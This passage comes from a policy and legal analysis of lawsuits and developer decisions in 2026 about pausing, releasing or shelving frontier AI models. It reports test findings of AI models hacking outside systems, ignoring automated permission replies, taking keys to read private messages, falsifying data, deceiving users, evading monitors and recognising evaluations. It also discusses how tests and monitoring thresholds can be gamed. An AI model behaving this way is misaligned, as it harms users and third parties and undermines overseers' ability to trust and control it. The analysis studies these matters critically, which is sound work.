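where $P$ is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, $H_p$ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the order, and $H_d$ is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. With human extinction as $H_p$, almost any value of $P$ would do. *Winter* prevents this, because plaintiffs have to show that the harm is likely before its size can help them. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected in dissent that courts had traditionally used a sliding scale, sometimes accepting a lower likelihood of harm from plaintiffs with a very strong legal case.

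On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies are violating California's unfair competition law and creating a public nuisance. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing human-level or superhuman general AI, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, that hack other people's computers, or that can escape their developers' control.

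*Winter* binds federal courts, but this case is in a state court. California judges weigh the plaintiffs' chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer before trial. They too want evidence of a realistic prospect that the defendant will do what the plaintiffs fear. The unfair competition law covers future conduct, since it applies to anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful practice, but private plaintiffs must already have lost money or property. That is probably why the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss the California Supreme Court accepted in 2023.

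The plaintiffs have much stronger evidence about hacking than about extinction. AI agents have already broken into outside systems, so a judge could reasonably find that it will happen again. On extinction, the plaintiffs cite warnings from the companies' own leaders, such as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. By Kaplan's formula, a 25% chance of disaster would justify almost any precaution. Amodei's estimate is weaker as evidence in court, because it falls short of "likely" if that means more likely than not, and because it concerns the whole future of AI rather than what these five companies will do before a trial ends.

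An injunction also has to fit the harm. A judge convinced about the hacking could order better confinement and monitoring of agents, which would address it without freezing all new models. The nonprofits would have to explain why only a freeze would work, and why a freeze would help even if developers elsewhere carried on. According to Bot Mutiny, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled as of November 13, the day after the nonprofits sued.

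State governments have brought similar cases. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September asked for an order barring it from developing new models without outside oversight. That request was still pending in mid-November, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) explains. After Florida filed the request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models, which may make it harder for Florida to show that harm would occur before trial. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If the states win, OpenAI will have the burden of proof from then on, although no legislature has assigned it that burden.

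AI companies face the same rules when they want an injunction. In September 2026, a federal judge denied xAI's request to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, xAI had waited almost three months after the governor signed the law before suing, and it hadn't shown irreparable harm. The company has appealed.

### Where should the burden lie?

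The best argument for making developers prove safety is that they have the evidence. They hold the weights, training records and private conversations, and they can run a new test in an afternoon. Sheahan and Carroll, working from outside, had to forecast from public conversations that were years old. Developers who may proceed until someone proves danger also benefit from not looking for problems, and having to prove safety would give them a reason to look for problems and explain them.

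The usual reasons for protecting a detainee are also weaker here. A detained man loses his liberty and has little means of showing that he would behave well if released. A developer loses revenue, at least for a while, and can stage the temptation as often as it likes. (If the model has interests of its own, restraining it needs more justification, but the developer is still the party best able to test it.)

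Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe amounts to a ban if nobody can meet the standard, and ruling out a rare catastrophe by sampling can take billions of replies without a failure. Delay also harms people, even if nobody can identify them. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because people were dying while promising drugs awaited approval, and in 1992 the agency created a faster route for drugs that treat serious diseases. A slow approval process for AI models could similarly hold back medical research, and large companies would be able to afford it more easily than small ones. If the state instead has to prove that a model is dangerous, it must at least specify the danger, and a developer can answer a specific accusation much more easily than a general suspicion.

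A legislature could split the burden of proof. The developer could proceed until its model failed an alignment test, and would then have to show that the model was safe enough. American drug law already does something similar for products on the market. In 1980, a federal appeals court reviewed the FDA's decision to withdraw approval of DES, a synthetic hormone that farmers used to fatten cattle. The court held that the agency first had to produce new evidence raising serious questions about the drug's safety, and that the manufacturers then had to show it was safe.

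In the earlier example, a test flags 585 of 10,000 models, and each flagged model has a 15% risk of being dangerous. If a regulator must prove that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, a flag isn't enough, so all 100 dangerous models can be released unless the regulator pays for more tests. If the developer of a flagged model must instead show that its risk is below 5%, and passing a second, independent test is enough to show this, nine dangerous models pass the second test. Together with the ten that passed the first, 19 dangerous models reach the public instead of 100, while about 25 harmless ones are restricted.

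A split burden works only if the law treats an untested model as having failed. Developers could also abuse the second test by repeating it. A dangerous model has only a 10% chance of passing once, but if the developer may run five independent tests and submit the best result, the chance of at least one pass is $1 - 0.9^5$, or about 41%. The regulator would therefore have to fix the number of attempts in advance. If the model recognizes both tests as tests, passing the second is also much weaker evidence of safety than these figures imply.

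Regulators would also need to make sure that the first test is sound. A poorly designed scenario that many harmless models fail would shift the burden of proof onto developers for no good reason, so a developer should be able to meet that burden by showing that the test was flawed.

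## What have developers done when a forecast was bad?

Few laws yet specify what a developer must do after a bad alignment test, so in 2026 developers mostly decided for themselves. Some of their decisions were about what people might do with a model rather than about misalignment.

### Restricting a model because of its users

Claw Times reported that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find software flaws on its own. Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, in a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic feared that criminals would use the model to break into computers, so it did not have to predict that the model would disobey anyone.

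Restricting access suits this kind of danger because a small number of users would cause most of the harm, and the company can turn them away. It does much less about misalignment, since a model that deceives its users will deceive honest ones too. The closest legal comparison is probably a license to buy explosives, where the authorities assess the buyer. OpenAI and Google have similar programs for their own models, and Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* points out that the models ordinary businesses can buy are therefore a step behind those the companies have built.

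In June, the U.S. government took a similar approach when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with customer-by-customer approval, because of security concerns (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). This was only a request, so nobody had to prove anything. But two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had issued the order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI could reasonably have expected an order too if it refused. An informal request is harder to challenge in court than an order because it gives a judge much less to review, even if the company feels it has no choice. OpenAI later launched the model and used one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the baseline for its next model.

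### The August slowdown

In July, OpenAI models compromised parts of Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume.

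On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It announced this forecast the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model with critical ability can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

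"Cannot rule out" is a very low standard of proof that puts the burden on whoever wants to continue, as American drug law does. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra and notified the White House, which described the notice as voluntary, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On August 18 OpenAI said that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development for safety reasons.

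OpenAI's slowdown was at least partly a response to an act that had already happened, the Hugging Face incident, much like the detention of someone who has already committed a crime. OpenAI's statement named the incident first among two reasons for urgency, and two weeks later the company wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to make its systems more secure. On the day of the first statement, however, it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

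The comparison is imperfect because Astra had nothing to do with the break-in. If the pause was a measure against Astra, OpenAI was judging Astra partly by what other models had done. The pause makes more sense as a measure against OpenAI's own research operation, which had let models reach the outside world. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or test in which models used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that, judging by later tests, the safeguards the company already used for its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, OpenAI had adequate safeguards but had failed to apply them everywhere, and that would justify a pause until the problem was fixed, whichever model was being developed.

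On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest run. On August 28, it restarted the large run it had paused, explaining that new safety and security requirements were in place. Better security is a good reason to resume after a break-in, but it isn't evidence that the model has become better aligned. OpenAI was testing Astra's alignment at the time and may have had that evidence too, but it did not say which result had satisfied it.

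Anthropic did not join the pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behavior that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The same article reports that every major AI company had recently reported cyber incidents, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

### Why OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

After further testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra did have critical hacking ability, so the August forecast was right. The company released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organizations got it first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

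The case for release relied largely on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol. In the honeypot test, the forbidden shortcut was to attack a system outside the task. In the simulated coding work, a serious flag marks behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot: attempts on a forbidden target | 56% of runs | 0% |
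| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks: serious flags | 0.135% of tasks | 0.063% |
| Apollo Research's simulated research task: falsified data labels | 36% of runs | 0.17% |

(OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, gives Sol's rate in what seems to be the same honeypot test as 48%. Either figure is far above zero.)

Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34 among 54,218 tasks, a difference too large to be chance. In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service without asking and used it to read Slack messages. Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and keys, even though it had fewer flags overall.

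Outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute was less reassuring. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, a design based on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects. Astra attacked outsiders in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they prohibited using it. It tried to ask the user's permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its notes show that it had recognized the replies as automated.

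These figures, which OpenAI published in its safety report, fit its claim that Astra respects explicit restrictions. Adding one instruction takes little effort, and it cut the attacks by about 97%. But with 500 runs, the remaining rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.4%, and no customer can list everything a model must not do. The institute also could not tell how much of Astra's behavior was due to it suspecting a simulation, which would make the 12% weaker evidence about real use. In a separate test where Astra helped with AI safety research, the institute found no sabotage.

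One group of testers found serious misconduct by Astra in a simulation. Apollo Research, which had only three days to test the model, found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. But in other Apollo tests, Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence of alignment or misalignment.

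OpenAI also admitted that Astra, whose notes revealed less than Sol's, could sometimes evade its monitors. It said this evidence came mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to evade them. OpenAI wrote that it was confident in releasing Astra because the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. It also set monitors to watch Astra whenever customers have it use tools, and to stop actions that look unauthorized.

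Being better than Sol is a sensible reason to release Astra if customers would otherwise keep using Sol. Sol produced 2.1 times as many serious flags, so if customers would give either model the same work, replacing Sol with Astra reduces the harm unless Astra's average incident is more than 2.1 times as bad. That seems unlikely for ordinary coding mistakes but quite possible for a model that can break into well-protected systems, and OpenAI's comparison doesn't show whether it is true. The absolute numbers matter too. At a million such tasks a day, Astra's rate would mean about 630 serious flags daily, though monitors might stop many of the actions behind them.

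### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. Ray reported that it was also willing to go beyond what users had asked for without checking back. According to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026), the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance that persistence against unauthorized behavior.

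GPT-6.1 Astra had therefore already deceived people, though only in tests. OpenAI needed a forecast only to conclude that the model would keep doing so with customers, often or seriously enough to outweigh its benefits. The test evidence is a stronger basis for action than suspicion of a hidden disposition, because testers had seen the deception and could presumably reproduce it. It is still weaker than the evidence after the Hugging Face incident, which had real victims.

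Shelving was also more severe than what OpenAI had done for GPT-6 Astra four weeks before. OpenAI could have offered the new model to a few approved customers with heavy monitoring. But approving customers does little to protect against a model that deceives the people it works for, and monitoring helps only if the deception is noticed. Jain added that development had to be safe inside the company as well as after release, which shelving alone does not ensure.

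Jain said publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", without specifying how high the bar was or how far below it the model fell. Both September decisions would fit a rule that a new model must behave at least as well as the one it replaces. GPT-6 Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have done worse than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has not described its decisions this way, so this rule is a guess.

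Such a rule would be easy to apply because nobody would have to agree on an acceptable rate of deception, but it would have two weaknesses. The total harm could keep rising as models became more capable, even if the rate of misbehavior never rose. Small increases in that rate would also be hard to detect. If the old model received 34 serious flags in OpenAI's coding simulation, a new one would need about 53 in the same number of tasks before the increase was unlikely to be due to chance, so a model could be 40% worse and still pass.

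Reports at the time disagreed about whether OpenAI had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra or delayed it. OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its place on November 17, seven weeks after shelving it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) compares the new model with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model sold to customers. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost, and OpenAI charged 20% less for input and output text. The smaller GPT-6.1 Sol had been on sale in the meantime, so the September decision held back only one model in that generation.

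Those results measure ability and price. They suggest that shelving GPT-6.1 Astra didn't set OpenAI back much, but they can't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra is more honest. Showing that would require OpenAI to give both models the same alignment tests and publish both rates, along with how often each model suspected it was being tested. The day after the launch, the company published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its general approach of confining models during research, testing their alignment and watching them closely during internal use, and guarding against misuse and misalignment after release.

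### How the decisions compare with detention law

The table compares the five decisions with the main safeguards of detention law.

| Safeguard | Mythos Preview, April | GPT-5.6, June | Training slowdown, August | GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Selected organizations only | Request for a staged release | Two-week pause in some training; largest run on hold | Release with monitoring; advanced hacking for testers only | Shelving |
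| Who decided | Anthropic | U.S. government made the request | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Triggering fact | Ability to find software flaws | Security concerns | A real break-in by other models, and Astra's possible hacking ability | Critical hacking ability | Deception and unauthorized actions in tests |
| Serious harm | Cyberattacks | Presumably cyberattacks | Cyberattacks by people or models | Cyberattacks by people or models | Described only in general terms |
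| Standard of proof | Anthropic's judgment | Officials' judgment | For hacking, ability that OpenAI "cannot rule out" | For hacking, a published threshold; for misalignment, better conduct than Sol's | A "bar" with no stated level |
| Independent hearing | No | No | No | No, but OpenAI published outside testers' findings | No |
| Less restrictive than a full stop | Yes | Yes | Yes: smaller runs continued | Yes | No, though GPT-6.1 Sol was on sale |
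| Way out | Approval as a trusted user | Approval of each customer | New security requirements; large run restarted August 28 | Gradual expansion of access | A successor model |

The developers did best at matching their measures to the danger. Four of the five decisions allowed some use of the model or let some of the work continue, and the fifth followed direct evidence of misconduct. They did worst at setting a standard of proof. OpenAI had a written threshold for hacking and published test results to explain why Astra had reached it. It had nothing comparable for misalignment, even though misalignment was the reason for its most severe decision.

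No independent judge heard arguments against the company's decision in any of these cases. This matters more when a company releases a model than when it restrains one, because a company that restrains its own product has already had its say. The people a released model might harm have no say, and they would want to argue that 60 attacks in 499 simulated runs were too many.

### Caution at work, or decisions nobody can check?

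The favorable view of this record starts from the sacrifices OpenAI made. OpenAI had written its rule about critical hacking ability more than a year before Astra reached that level, and it acted while the evidence was still inconclusive. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. In September it gave up a product that it had expected to launch within weeks. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI also published findings by outside testers that made its own model look worse.

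Critics can object that a company that sets its own standard can also change it. Anthropic had agreed to pause development if its models reached certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The same article reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive to talk less about AI's dangers. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of its leaders recommends safeguards. Top leadership can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result, so everyone involved works for the company or sits on its board.

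Commercial pressure doesn't always favor releasing a model. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). A company that can't serve all its customers gives up less by delaying another demanding model. Announcing a delay can also make a company look responsible, and the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

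The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had shelved the model, and OpenAI confirmed it later the same day. It therefore seems unlikely that OpenAI shelved the model for show. But the public also learned of a major alignment decision from a newspaper rather than from the company. If OpenAI had released the model despite equally bad test results, outsiders might never have known how close the decision was.

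Both views can be right. The costs are good evidence that OpenAI took some forecasts seriously, but they don't show that its threshold for an acceptable result was right or consistent. Outsiders can't tell why OpenAI accepted UK AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra's deception, because it never put the two on a common scale.

The same problem may soon arise with monitoring. In its report on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promised not to let its ability to monitor models decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. The report gives no figure for the limit, so OpenAI could choose one that its next model meets.
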